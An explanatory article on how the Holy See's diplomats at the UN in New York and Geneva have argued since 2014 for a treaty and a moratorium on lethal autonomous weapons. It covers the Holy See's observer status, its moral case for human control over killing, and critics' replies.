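# The Holy See's diplomats at the United Nations on AI and autonomous weapons

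## The two missions, their leaders and their powers

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, keeps permanent diplomatic missions at the United Nations in New York and Geneva. Since 2014 its diplomats have argued in UN meetings that no machine should decide to kill a human being. They now ask states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons and to agree to a moratorium (a halt to developing and using them) during the negotiations. The Holy See has no vote in the UN General Assembly, but in the Geneva treaty body where states discuss these weapons it is a full party, with the same formal rights as the United States or Russia.

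### Autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict

A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a legal definition, so this is a working description. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who heads the Geneva mission, similarly described systems "capable of selecting targets and attacking them in a totally autonomous manner" in *From AI to Outer Space*, a 2025 interview with the National Catholic Register.

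The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the late 1980s with a built-in warhead, is a simple example. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. The drone circles and scans for radar signals. When it detects a signal that matches a type in its memory, it dives onto the radar and explodes. The crew chooses the area, the time and the kind of target, but nobody chooses the particular radar. The Harpy is built to hit equipment, whereas the Holy See objects most sharply to systems that would pick out people.

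International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs any such attack. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage expected. The Harpy's sensor cannot distinguish a radar in an empty field from the same radar beside a full school, although they are very different targets in law. The crew therefore have to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage before launch, using what they know about the area at the time.

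The Holy See is a party to the main treaties of humanitarian law. It joined the four Geneva Conventions in 1951 and their Additional Protocols in 1985, according to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Ratified conventions by Holy See*. Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for protection of civilians, houses of worship in wartime* reports that Balestrero told a meeting on 3 November 2026 that the law's obligations fall on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines or algorithms". On this view, if a weapon hits the wrong target, a person or state must still answer for it.

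### Why the Holy See is an observer

The Holy See is distinct from Vatican City State, the small territory created by the 1929 Lateran Treaty between the Holy See and Italy. *Our History*, by the Holy See's mission to the UN, describes the territory as "almost a pedestal" for the Holy See's much larger authority. Other governments exchange ambassadors with the Holy See, not the city state, and the mission counts full diplomatic relations with 183 countries. International law also allows the Holy See to enter into treaties as the legal equal of a state.

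The Holy See has been a Permanent Observer at the UN since 6 April 1964. The State of Palestine is the only other non-member state with an observer mission in Geneva, according to UN Geneva's *Non-Member States*. The New York mission says that the Holy See is an observer "by its own choice", mainly to stay neutral in specific political disputes. A full member has to vote on such disputes or visibly abstain.

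In 1944 the Holy See made tentative inquiries about joining the new organisation. The US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, replied that so small a state could not carry out the duties of membership, which might include taking part in the use of force. The Holy See never applied. Sixty years later Archbishop Celestino Migliore, its observer in New York, said that it had no vote because it had chosen not to have one, and that it could still ask for membership one day. It is fair to call the Holy See's position since 1944 a choice, but that description leaves out Hull's early discouragement.

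Some critics think the Holy See should not have even observer status. Catholics for Choice, a group that opposes the Church's positions on reproductive health, has campaigned against that status since 1999. Its pamphlet *The Catholic church at the UN* (2013) argues that the Church should take part as a non-governmental organisation, as other religions do. This would make a practical difference to the weapons talks, because non-governmental organisations can speak at many UN meetings but cannot join a disarmament treaty or block a decision of its parties. UN member states have so far done the opposite, expanding the Holy See's rights in 2004.

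### What its diplomats may do in each forum

**The General Assembly.** All 193 UN members sit in the Assembly, and its First Committee deals with disarmament. The Holy See used to speak in the Assembly by courtesy and needed a member state's help to circulate its papers. Resolution 58/314 of 1 July 2004 gave it the right to speak and to circulate papers itself. In its statement that day, the Holy See thanked the Assembly for adopting the resolution by consensus (Holy See, 2004). *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations*, by the Holy See Mission to the UN, reproduces the resolution and its ten-point annex. A note by the Secretary-General (United Nations, 2004) explains how each point works in practice.

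Under these rules the Holy See's diplomats may:

- speak in the yearly general debate, and on any agenda item after the last member state on the list
- reply to other speakers
- have their papers issued directly as official documents
- raise points of order on proceedings that involve the Holy See, without challenging the chair's ruling
- co-sponsor a draft resolution that mentions the Holy See, but never as its only sponsor.

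The Holy See's diplomats may not vote, put forward candidates or move to close a debate. They may sponsor only draft resolutions that mention the Holy See, which a draft on autonomous weapons normally would not. They can still argue for such a draft and lobby other delegations to support it.

However, the Holy See belongs to at least one of the UN's specialised agencies, so it can take part in any UN conference open to "all States" on the same terms as a UN member. According to the United Nations note, that includes a vote and an alphabetical seat among the other states. For example, the Holy See had no vote on the Assembly resolution that called the negotiations for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but it took part in them, as the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Holy See* records. It signed and ratified the treaty on the first possible day, 20 September 2017, according to ICAN's *Holy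 See*, a profile by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. If the Assembly called an "all States" conference on autonomous weapons, the Holy See could vote there too.

**The Security Council.** Only the council's fifteen members vote, and five of them hold a veto. The Holy See may observe open meetings and may speak when the council agrees to its request. It has spoken on the regulation of armaments and the protection of civilians, for example. It usually speaks in open debates, where the council hears many speakers from outside its membership. An open debate on 24 November 2026 dealt with conflict resolution and rapid technological change. Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, addressed it for the International Committee of the Red Cross, which is not a state. A speech in such a debate puts a position on record but gives the speaker no part in any decision.

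The **Human Rights Council** in Geneva has 47 elected members, who serve three-year terms. *Peacocks & Procedure*, a guide for new delegates (Last and Lee, 2026), explains that members vote and get longer speaking times, while all other states attend as observers. The Holy See is less of an exception here than in New York, because most UN members are also observers at any given time. Unlike them, it cannot stand for election. Its support also does not count towards the sixteen members needed to call a special session.

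The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The Holy See is a full party to it. The UN Treaty Collection's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* records that the Holy See acceded on 22 July 1997 and accepted the first three protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, and incendiary weapons. *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), listed 128 parties in March 2025. The UN members Iran, Indonesia and North Korea were not among them.

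In a declaration attached to its accession, the Holy See called the changes made so far to the protocol on mines "insufficient and inadequate" and said it was joining to support a total ban on anti-personnel mines. States signed such a ban that December, but as a separate treaty, which willing governments had negotiated outside the CCW.

Since 2017, CCW parties have discussed autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts. About every five years they also hold a Review Conference, which can open negotiations on a new protocol. As a party, the Holy See speaks among the states and can propose protocols and submit its own papers. It submitted a position paper on autonomous weapons at the November 2026 Review Conference, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

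The parties decide by consensus, which means that a proposal passes only if no party formally objects. On paper this makes the Holy See as powerful as any military power, because its objection alone could stop a decision. It could reject a text that it found too weak, but that would leave no text at all, and the Holy See wants a decision. The same rule lets any state that is developing autonomous weapons block one, as the parties knew when they met in November 2026. The Holy See has full rights in this forum but no vote in the General Assembly, where a majority is enough.

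### The Permanent Observers

A Permanent Observer, roughly an ambassador without a vote, heads each mission. The CCW meets in Geneva, so the mission there does most of the detailed work on autonomous weapons. Pope Francis appointed Balestrero to lead it on 21 June 2023, according to the National Catholic Register's *Pope Francis Appoints New Permanent Observer to the UN in Geneva* (2023). An earlier envoy had first raised autonomous weapons nine years before. Balestrero still held the post in November 2026, when he gave the speech on humanitarian law quoted above. GCatholic's *Holy See Representation* lists him as under-secretary of the Vatican's foreign ministry from 2009 to 2013. His mission follows almost 40 international agencies, and he told the National Catholic Register that artificial intelligence comes up in nearly all of them, in fields as different as health and trade. He said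 that in 2024 the mission became the first diplomatic mission in Geneva to hold a colloquium on artificial intelligence.

The New York post changed hands in 2026. Pope Francis had appointed Archbishop Gabriele Caccia to it on 16 November 2019, and he was due to start two months later, according to the Holy See Mission to the UN's *Pope Francis Appoints Archbishop Gabriele Giordano Caccia Permanent Observer* (2019). On 7 March 2026 Pope Leo XIV made him nuncio, or papal ambassador, to the United States, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2026). The post was then vacant until 25 July, when Leo appointed Archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis, who had been nuncio in the United Arab Emirates and Yemen. El-Kassis holds doctorates in civil and canon law and has worked in the Vatican's foreign ministry, according to the Holy See Mission to the UN's *Appointment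 of the Permanent Observer of the Holy See*. By October he was speaking on disarmament in a General Assembly committee. Catholic Culture's *Holy See ‘deeply concerned’ by withdrawals from international weapons treaties* reports that he criticised states that had left the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

When a mission has no head, or its head is away, a chargé d'affaires runs it and speaks for it. More senior officials come from Rome for larger occasions. The Secretary of State is the Pope's chief minister, and the Secretary for Relations with States is in effect the foreign minister. One of the two usually gives the Holy See's speech in the Assembly's general debate. Archbishop Paul Gallagher signed the nuclear ban treaty in 2017 as Secretary for Relations with States. Popes have also addressed the Assembly, though rarely.

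### Diplomatic statements and papal texts

All of these diplomats answer to the Secretariat of State, and their statements at the UN give the Holy See's official position. These statements are not Church teaching, and Catholics have no religious duty to accept them. The diplomats quote Church teaching from other documents, which differ in authority.

Of the Church documents relevant here, an encyclical ranks highest. It is a formal letter from the Pope to the whole Church, and often to everyone else. Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas*, of May 2026, is an encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI. A doctrinal note ranks below an encyclical, and a Vatican department issues it with the Pope's approval. *Antiqua et nova*, of January 2025, is a doctrinal note on artificial and human intelligence. A papal message, such as the one for the World Day of Peace each 1 January, generally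 ranks lower still. It is the Pope's own text, but he writes it for a particular occasion.

The order of the last two is not fixed. The Church judges the weight of a papal statement by the kind of document, how often the Pope repeats the point and how he expresses it, so a message that restates settled teaching can carry more weight than messages usually do.

Diplomats also choose what to take from these texts. According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas que eligen* (2026), the position paper of November 2026 repeated the encyclical's call to stop the technological arms race. That same week Cardinal Michael Czerny, presenting the encyclical in Sofia, said that the Pope regards just war theory as superseded. The paper kept to humanitarian law and did not dispute that armed defence can be legitimate, so a government could agree with it without giving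 up its army.

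## 2014 to 2022: the moral case against autonomous weapons and its critics

The Holy See's case against autonomous weapons starts from the moral claim that only a person can rightly decide to kill another person. Its Geneva mission put this claim to the CCW parties in 2014 and defended it over the next seven years, while also raising practical worries about errors, accountability and new wars. Critics answered that machines might one day kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, and that a commander who launches such a weapon has already made the decision to kill.

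### The argument of 2014

Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's Permanent Observer in Geneva, made its first full statement on autonomous weapons on 13 May 2014, at the CCW's first expert meeting about them. He had touched on the subject six months earlier, in a speech mainly about remotely piloted drones. In that speech, *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones, November 14, 2013*, Tomasi (2013) said that an automated system follows its program and has no "innate capacity to tell right from wrong".

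In 2014 Archbishop Tomasi said that machines could not replace humans in decisions over life and death, even if programmers made them follow the law of war, according to the text in Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi*. He argued that such decisions call for compassion and insight, which are "neither replaceable nor programmable".

The Holy See's diplomats did not number the steps of their argument, but their papers from 2014 to 2017 support this version:

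1. Killing a person in war can be right, and lawful, only if someone makes a moral judgment about it.
2. Only a conscious subject who can answer for the decision can make a moral judgment.
3. A machine is not such a subject.
4. So nobody may hand the decision to a machine.

Most of the first premise comes from Tomasi's speech. His successor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, gave the clearest wording of the third when he told a 2017 meeting that a machine is "only a complex set of circuits" and cannot become a morally responsible agent. The quotation comes from *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the lawyer Diego Mauri's study of the Holy See's statements from 2014 to 2019.

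The first premise could require either a judgment about each attack as it happens or a single judgment about the whole operation before launch. The conclusion follows only if each attack needs its own judgment, because otherwise a commander could judge the operation beforehand and leave the rest to the machine. Mauri takes the Holy See to mean a judgment about each attack, with human control present in every engagement.

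Tomasi also argued on practical grounds that a government that risks no soldiers would find it politically easier to go to war, that other states would copy the weapons, and that no one would be held sufficiently accountable for violations of the law. Later papers added the risks of hacking and biased software.

Better engineering could answer some of these worries. Mauri calls the objection that today's machines cannot obey the law "inevitably temporary", because it will no longer apply once they perform as well as people. The worry that these weapons make war easier may grow as the machines improve. The numbered argument does not depend on performance. Tomasi made the same point when he said that software that made a weapon comply with the law, "even if possible, is not sufficient".

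### Prudence and control: the papers of 2015 and 2016

*The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, by De La Rochefoucauld and Saldi, reprints the mission's next two papers. In the first, dated 16 April 2015, the mission argued that machines lack "prudence", which it used in the sense of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas to mean the virtue of applying general knowledge to particular cases.

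The Holy See's mission used a judge as its model. Judges deal with gaps in the law, conflicting rules and overly vague terms, and sometimes they must break the letter of a rule to save its purpose. The mission asked how anyone could program a system to break its own rules. Programmers can write exceptions, but only for situations they have thought of.

The mission also drew on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that meeting another person face to face awakens the conscience. A soldier who is present may notice suffering, hold fire or reopen a dialogue. The mission wrote that armed machines "are like psychopaths, insensitive to signs of suffering".

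The Holy See wanted a narrower ban than this language suggests. Its 2015 proposal covered weapons that can both kill and escape effective human control. The mission said expressly that autonomy as such was not the target, so the ban could cover a crude automatic weapon but might not cover a more autonomous one under firm control.

One of its reasons was that nobody can guarantee what complex software will do, and it cited the theory of algorithms in support. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever do some forbidden thing. But engineers can often prove that a particular program will never do it, so this limit does not rule out every weapon.

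The paper of 7 April 2016 asked the CCW for a prohibition and gave three tests of human control:

- **Supervision:** can a person switch off the autonomous mode at any time?
- **Predictability:** does the user know all the ways in which the weapon could behave?
- **Environment:** does the user know the area's boundaries, the people and objects inside it, and the events likely to happen there?

Control is "significant" only if the answer to all three questions is yes. The mission added that sophisticated weapons had failed to defeat terrorism. That may be true, but it is an objection to most modern weapons and has little to do with whether a person or a machine decides to fire.

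Jurkovič presented the paper on 11 April and argued for acting early. States had mostly restricted landmines, chemical weapons and cluster munitions after great loss of life. Tomasi had already pointed to a better precedent, the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995 before armies had used them on the battlefield.

### An ambulance enters the search area

Suppose an army expects enemy supply trucks on a country road. An officer launches a loitering munition, a circling attack drone like the Harpy. For one hour, it is set to attack any vehicle inside a marked area that has the size, shape and heat of a heavy truck. She has no radio link to recall it. After forty minutes, an ambulance of about the same size drives into the area.

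Humanitarian law protects ambulances. If the drone hits this one because its sensor cannot tell the two vehicles apart, that is an error that a better sensor might have prevented.

A drone with the better sensor would recognise the ambulance and leave it alone. But the ambulance might stop beside a real supply truck to pick up an injured villager. If the software estimated that the likely civilian harm was below the limit the officer entered before launch, it would send the drone into the truck. That limit might be lawful, but in the Holy See's view the moral decision would still be missing, because no person would have considered this truck with the ambulance beside it. An officer watching a screen might have waited five minutes for the ambulance to leave.

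A critic would say that the officer made her decision at launch. She chose the area, the hour, the type of vehicle and how much harm to accept, and she knew that ambulances use roads. Gunners who shell a distant crossroads also cannot see who arrives while the shell is in the air. If she set the limit on harm carelessly, she still made a judgment, though a bad one.

The critic seems to be right when the weapon operates in a small area for a few minutes. The reply weakens as the area and time grow, because the officer's one judgment has to cover more situations she never imagined.

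The 2016 tests follow the same pattern. The drone fails on supervision, since she cannot recall it, and on environment, since she does not know who will drive in. It comes closer to passing on predictability, because it applies a fixed profile. It would nearly pass all three if she had a video link with an abort button and the road had no civilian traffic. But the mission wanted the environment to be "perfectly circumscribed and known", and few battlefields are. Taken literally, its tests would also count against much ordinary artillery.

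Robert Latiff, a retired US Air Force major general who teaches ethics at the University of Notre Dame, told Sadowski (2021) for *Push to ban 'killer robots' gets a boost from the Vatican and the pope* that existing law was enough and that a treaty would be almost impossible to verify. But he also suggested that states limit these weapons to well-defined military battlefields, a proposal similar to the third test.

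### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks autonomous weapons could behave more ethically than human soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he pointed out that a robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is certain, and that it has no fear or anger to cloud its judgment. He contrasted this with a US Army survey in Iraq in which about one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating non-combatants.

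Arkin had also designed an "ethical governor", a program that sits between the targeting software and the weapon. It checks each proposed attack against prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks any attack that breaks one. He did not claim that a machine fit for the battlefield existed. He thought such a machine should do better than soldiers actually do, and he later preferred a moratorium to a ban while researchers found out whether a machine could meet that standard.

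In 2014 Tomasi used the phrase "ethical governor" without naming Arkin, and replied that such a program would still leave humans out of the decision. This repeats the argument from principle, which Arkin's evidence does not address.

In its 2015 paper, the mission answered the point about soldiers more directly. It conceded that combatants can lose self-control and commit terrible abuses, but replied that an officer with serious training in the law and in human values can reduce the barbarity of war. This reply compares machines with a good officer, whereas Arkin compared them with soldiers as they are, including the one in ten.

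Suppose that in a hundred similar raids soldiers wrongly kill ten civilians and machines wrongly kill six. The Holy See could doubt the figures, or it could hold that a human should decide even if four more civilians die. In its papers of 2014 to 2016, it gives many reasons to doubt that machines could do so well, and it also insists that a human should decide. The largest gap in its argument is that the papers do not discuss what to do if following this principle would lead to more deaths.

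The mission also replied that "moral machines" usually have a utilitarian morality built in, which adds up benefits and harms, and that nobody had justified this choice. This objection only partly fits Arkin's governor, which works mainly with prohibitions. It does apply to proportionality, where the software has to put numbers on civilian harm and military advantage. The 2016 paper called these concepts unquantifiable, although human commanders also have to compare them.

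Tomasi also appealed to mercy, saying that studies of soldiers show an innate aversion to killing, but he did not name the studies. The best-known research of this kind is by the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed in 1947 that at most a quarter of American infantrymen fired in combat. Later historians doubted that he had the data to support this. Mauri notes that the law does not require a soldier to spare a lawful target, so even if the aversion is real, compassion gives the Holy See a moral argument but not yet a legal one.

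The mission looked for the legal link in the Martens Clause. The clause, first adopted in an 1899 treaty and repeated in the CCW's preamble, keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases where no treaty rule applies. The Holy See alluded to the clause in April 2018 and named it that August. States disagree about how much the clause can forbid by itself, so it is easier to use it to argue for a new treaty than to prove that autonomous weapons are already illegal.

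### Does a machine offend the victim's dignity?

Jurkovič said in 2017 that, for a machine, a human person is "only a datum, a set of numbers ...". This remark expresses the dignity argument, which is that a killing wrongs the victim in an additional way if nobody involved recognises the victim as a person, even if the victim is a soldier and a lawful target.

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubted this in *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016). He argued that people use the word "dignity" so widely that it has lost much of its force, and he wanted to reserve it for a core of grave violations. He also found it hard to see why, for the victim, death by an autonomous weapon is more degrading than death by a missile that a person fired from far away.

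The mission's own examples tend to support him. In 2015 it warned of the terror of living under machines that might strike at any moment, and compared this with the siren of the Stuka dive-bomber, which had a human pilot, and the sound of the V1 flying bomb.

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, came to a milder conclusion in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019). She accepted that these weapons can offend against dignity in several senses, but found that other weapons and technologies do so too. She advised opponents not to rely on dignity alone but to combine it with other objections, as the Holy See's papers do.

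The papers up to 2016 do not directly answer the charge that dignity is too vague. Catholic teaching does have an answer, which is that every person has dignity because God created them in his image. Mauri traces this idea through the Holy See's statements on the law of war. This belief gives "dignity" a firmer meaning, but a government that does not share the belief has no reason to accept that meaning.

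Speaking for the Holy See in 2014, Tomasi said that autonomous weapons have "like drones, a huge deficit", so he was willing to criticise remote killing as well. This position is consistent, but it makes the dignity argument less useful as a reason to ban autonomous weapons in particular.

A defender could instead base the argument on the chance to refuse. A bomber crew at high altitude cannot see its victims' faces, but it can still turn back, whereas the officer with the loitering munition gave up that chance at launch, more than forty minutes before the strike. The argument then depends on how much time passes between the last human judgment and the death, which is a matter of degree.

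### Who answers for the death?

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the classic form of the responsibility argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). A just war requires that someone can fairly take responsibility for each death. Sparrow considered three candidates for the deaths that a truly autonomous weapon causes:

- The programmers cannot fairly take the blame for choices that they could not predict, especially if they warned of the risk.
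- The commander did not determine the choice either.
- The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would mean nothing.

Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong.

In 2015, the mission said that final responsibility lies with the authority that put the machine into action, and quoted a legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. It feared that the authority would escape responsibility by blaming a software bug, a design fault or jammed communications. Tomasi's phrase "accountability vacuum" sounds like Sparrow's argument, but the mission did not share Sparrow's view that no one can fairly be held responsible.

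States could deal with much of the mission's worry by making commanders liable for whatever their weapons do and by requiring records of each attack. Sparrow's problem would remain, because the liability rule would punish people for events they could not foresee. His problem arises with weapons that learn and change their behaviour after launch. It hardly arises in the ambulance example, since the officer chose a fixed profile and a limit and can answer for both.

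Mauri stresses that the Holy See would object even if lawyers assigned responsibility perfectly. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow also moved towards an argument based on respect for the enemy, but he admitted that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually allow.

### Drone swarms and the 2021 Review Conference

Glatz reported in *Vatican official* that in November 2018 Jurkovič was still asking the CCW parties for a "courageous and enlightened decision" to prohibit the weapons. By 2021 time was short, because a Review Conference was due in December and the expert group's mandate ended that year, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

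On 3 August 2021 the mission raised a new danger, "swarms of 'kamikaze' mini-drones" in cities. According to Catholic News Agency's *Vatican* (2021), it warned that a system that learns from too few examples may pick up a bias that nobody notices. If most of the pickup trucks in its training images carried fighters, for instance, it might treat a farmer's pickup as a target. The mission also said that a swarm behaves partly at random, which could make its effects indiscriminate.

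The second reason needs more support, because artillery shells also scatter at random and the law still permits them in many cases. A better reason may be that drones in a swarm react to one another, so we can learn little from testing one drone about how fifty will behave together.

The mission connected these dangers to the rule of distinction. Catholic Review's *Vatican* (2021) quotes its warning that a self-learning weapon might turn on non-combatants "in order to maximize efficiency". These objections are practical, and enough testing might resolve them for a given weapon. The next day the mission returned to its objection in principle, that nobody can program the human capacity for moral judgment into a machine.

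For the Review Conference the Holy See submitted working paper CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3. UNODA lists its title as *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Msgr. John Putzer, the mission's chargé d'affaires, also spoke at the conference. He asked for "adequate, meaningful, and consistent human supervision", and Zengarini, in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*, reports what he meant by each word:

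- **Adequate** supervision preserves ethical principles and ensures that the weapon complies with humanitarian law.
- **Meaningful** supervision keeps the human person as the guide for research, development and use, even where no specific rule exists. Putzer cited the Martens Clause here.
- **Consistent** supervision means that the weapon can never contradict the main purpose that the human authority has set.

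The last condition is the most concrete, but the drone in the ambulance example would probably meet it, because the officer wanted to destroy supply trucks and the drone destroyed one. The case would depend on the meaning of "adequate", which raises the old question of whether one judgment before launch is enough. "Supervision" may also be a weaker requirement than Tomasi's in 2014, since a supervisor can watch and intervene without choosing each target.

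Putzer said the Holy See was disappointed with the expert group's results. He repeated its call for treaty negotiations, with a moratorium in the meantime, and proposed an international organisation for AI. As Arms Control Today's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* explains, the consensus rule had let a few states, notably Russia and the United States, hold up binding limits. The parties agreed only to continue the talks in 2022.

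## 2023 to February 2026: the call for a moratorium, a treaty and an AI organisation

After the Review Conference of 2021, the Holy See still wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, a moratorium until states had agreed on it, and an international organisation for AI. From 2023 its diplomats pressed these demands in the UN's main bodies in New York as well as in Geneva. In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The diplomats backed his call every year until 2025, but their statements differed on which weapons the treaty should ban.

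### Gallagher's speech of September 2023

Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Vatican's foreign minister, called for a moratorium, a treaty and an AI organisation in the General Assembly on 26 September 2023. In *Rebuilding trust and reigniting global solidarity*, Gallagher (2023) asked states to start negotiating a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and to observe a moratorium until the negotiations ended. He said weapons need "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight" because only human beings can judge the ethical impact of their actions.

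AI took up a small part of a speech that also covered Ukraine, nuclear weapons and religious freedom, but The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules*, an Associated Press report, ranks his remarks on AI among the most extensive from the Assembly's rostrum that year. The report also gives two objections. Some countries worry that a ban on autonomous weapons would restrict them if an enemy or an armed group built such weapons. It is also unclear where autonomous weapons begin and existing computer-aided systems end.

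A moratorium worsens the first worry, because states would have to stop before anyone had agreed how to check that others had stopped too. Tomasi gave a partial answer in his 2014 speech, which Vatican Radio published. He thought that smaller states and armed groups probably could not develop complex autonomous weapons, but could easily copy them once a large state had done so. Large states would therefore protect themselves by not developing them. This argument was more plausible before small armed drones became cheap and common.

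### Balestrero at the expert group in 2024

Balestrero addressed the CCW's expert group on 4 March and 26 August 2024. In March he said that machines are "objects and not subjects" and cannot answer for their actions. *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (Merlo, 2024) reports that he urged the group to concentrate on prohibiting and regulating the weapons, and does not mention a moratorium.

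In August 2024, Balestrero (2024) said in *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero* that it was "of the utmost urgency" to agree on a "solid legally binding instrument" and, in the meantime, on an immediate moratorium on the development and use of autonomous weapons. He found it "profoundly distressing" that battlefields were becoming "testing grounds for more and more sophisticated weapons".

An earlier observer in Geneva, Archbishop Fortunatus Nwachukwu, had made the same complaint to the group on 6 March 2023. He said that conflicts were becoming "playgrounds" for testing weapons, and mentioned kamikaze and swarm drones. *The Church's call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity*, by the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales, quotes him. It also cites a UN panel that investigated the war in Libya. The panel reported in 2021 that autonomous weapons there "were programmed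 to attack targets" without a data link to an operator. This describes how the weapons could work, but does not show that one of them killed anybody on its own. Balestrero named no particular war or weapon. Armies were trying out new drones in combat by 2024, but many had a human pilot.

Most of his August statement dealt with the "rolling text", a draft that the group's chair revised as states commented on it. Balestrero supported the chair's plan to identify systems that are wholly or partly incompatible with humanitarian law, so that states could prohibit or restrict them accordingly. For example, states might prohibit a weapon that can never tell a soldier from a farmer, and allow another only on the open sea, where there are few civilians.

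He also welcomed the draft's references to "appropriate control" and "human judgement", but asked for more clarity about both. He did not propose definitions, although his mission's 2016 paper had set out three fairly strict tests of control.

Finally, he pointed to a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna that April as a sign of a growing "conscience publique", the French term for the "public conscience" in the Martens Clause. The conference is modest evidence of what the public thinks, since such meetings mostly attract diplomats, experts and campaigners.

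### The New York statements

Caccia led the New York mission throughout these years. The mission backed Guterres's deadline in the General Assembly's First Committee every October from 2023 to 2025. Its *Statement at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2023) supported a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons "that function without human control or oversight" and urged states not to develop them in the meantime. In 2024 the Holy See told the committee that humans alone should control these weapons, guided by individual conscience. In that year's debate on conventional weapons, it repeated its request that states not develop them, in almost the same words.

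The mission spoke on the subject more often in 2025. In *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Gabriele Caccia*, delivered to the Disarmament Commission on 7 April, Caccia (2025) encouraged states to establish a legal framework for new technologies with possible military uses, including AI. He accepted that this might be beyond the immediate scope of the Commission, which makes recommendations but does not negotiate treaties. On 22 May, in a debate on protecting civilians, the Holy See (2025) supported a treaty prohibiting LAWS by 2026, without limiting the ban to systems that lack human control.

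On 25 September Gallagher addressed a Security Council debate on AI, according to Independent Catholic News' *Statement by Archbishop Gallagher at UN Security Council Debate on AI* (2025). In the Holy See's (2025) published text, he called for an immediate moratorium and a treaty to keep decisions over life and death "under meaningful human control". He also warned that AI in nuclear command and control would add unknown risks to an already fragile system of deterrence.

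Three weeks later Caccia (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Gabriele Caccia*, told the First Committee that autonomous weapons "transgress every legal, security, humanitarian and, above all, ethical boundary". On 24 October the Holy See (2025) compared them with landmines, which anyone can set off by accident; LiCAS News identifies Caccia as the speaker. The comparison works better as an argument about missing human judgment than about indiscriminate harm, because a mine also kills without anyone choosing the victim, but it cannot tell a soldier from a child, as a good sensor might.

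### Which weapons would the treaty ban?

The main statements compare as follows.

| Statement | What the treaty would do | What states should do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Gallagher, September 2023 | "govern" LAWS | observe a moratorium until negotiations end |
| Holy See, October 2023 | ban LAWS that function without human control or oversight | refrain from developing them |
| Balestrero, August 2024 | ban some systems and restrict others | observe an immediate moratorium on development and use |
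| Holy See, May 2025 | ban LAWS | no request |
| Holy See, September 2025 | keep decisions over life and death under meaningful human control | observe an immediate moratorium on development or use |
| Holy See, 24 October 2025 | ban LAWS | refrain from developing or employing them |

Many warships carry a gun that detects and shoots down incoming missiles automatically, while a sailor watches and can stop it. The October 2023 wording would allow this gun, because a person oversees it. The May 2025 wording would ban it only if it counts as a LAWS, and states have not agreed on a definition of that term. In his speech of 17 October 2025, Caccia described LAWS as weapons that "operate without meaningful human control". If that is the definition, both wordings ban roughly the same weapons, and the remaining dispute is over what counts as "meaningful" control.

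Guterres proposed a treaty to prohibit weapons that nobody controls or oversees and that "cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law", and to regulate all other autonomous weapons. The Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales quotes his proposal in full. When the Holy See's New York mission quoted him, it left out the condition about humanitarian law.

Read strictly, Guterres's wording would ban a weapon without human control only if it also could not comply with the law, while the Holy See's would ban it either way. This fits the Holy See's position since 2014 that compliance with the law is not enough. But the mission may have just shortened his sentence without meaning to change the proposal. Its First Committee statements also leave out his proposal to regulate the remaining weapons, though Balestrero came closer to supporting it in Geneva.

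The interim requests also differ. A moratorium requires agreement among states, whereas any state can refrain on its own. In 2023 and 2024 the New York mission asked states to refrain only from developing the weapons, so a state that already had some could have kept using them. Caccia added "employing" to the request in October 2025. None of the statements in the table specifically addresses selling or storing autonomous weapons, or includes a way to check that a government has stopped developing them.

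### Francis on choices and decisions

The diplomats drew on two texts by Pope Francis. The first, *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (Francis, 2023), was his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024. He called research on autonomous weapons "a cause for grave ethical concern" and argued that remote control had already made war colder by weakening people's sense of the devastation and of their own responsibility.

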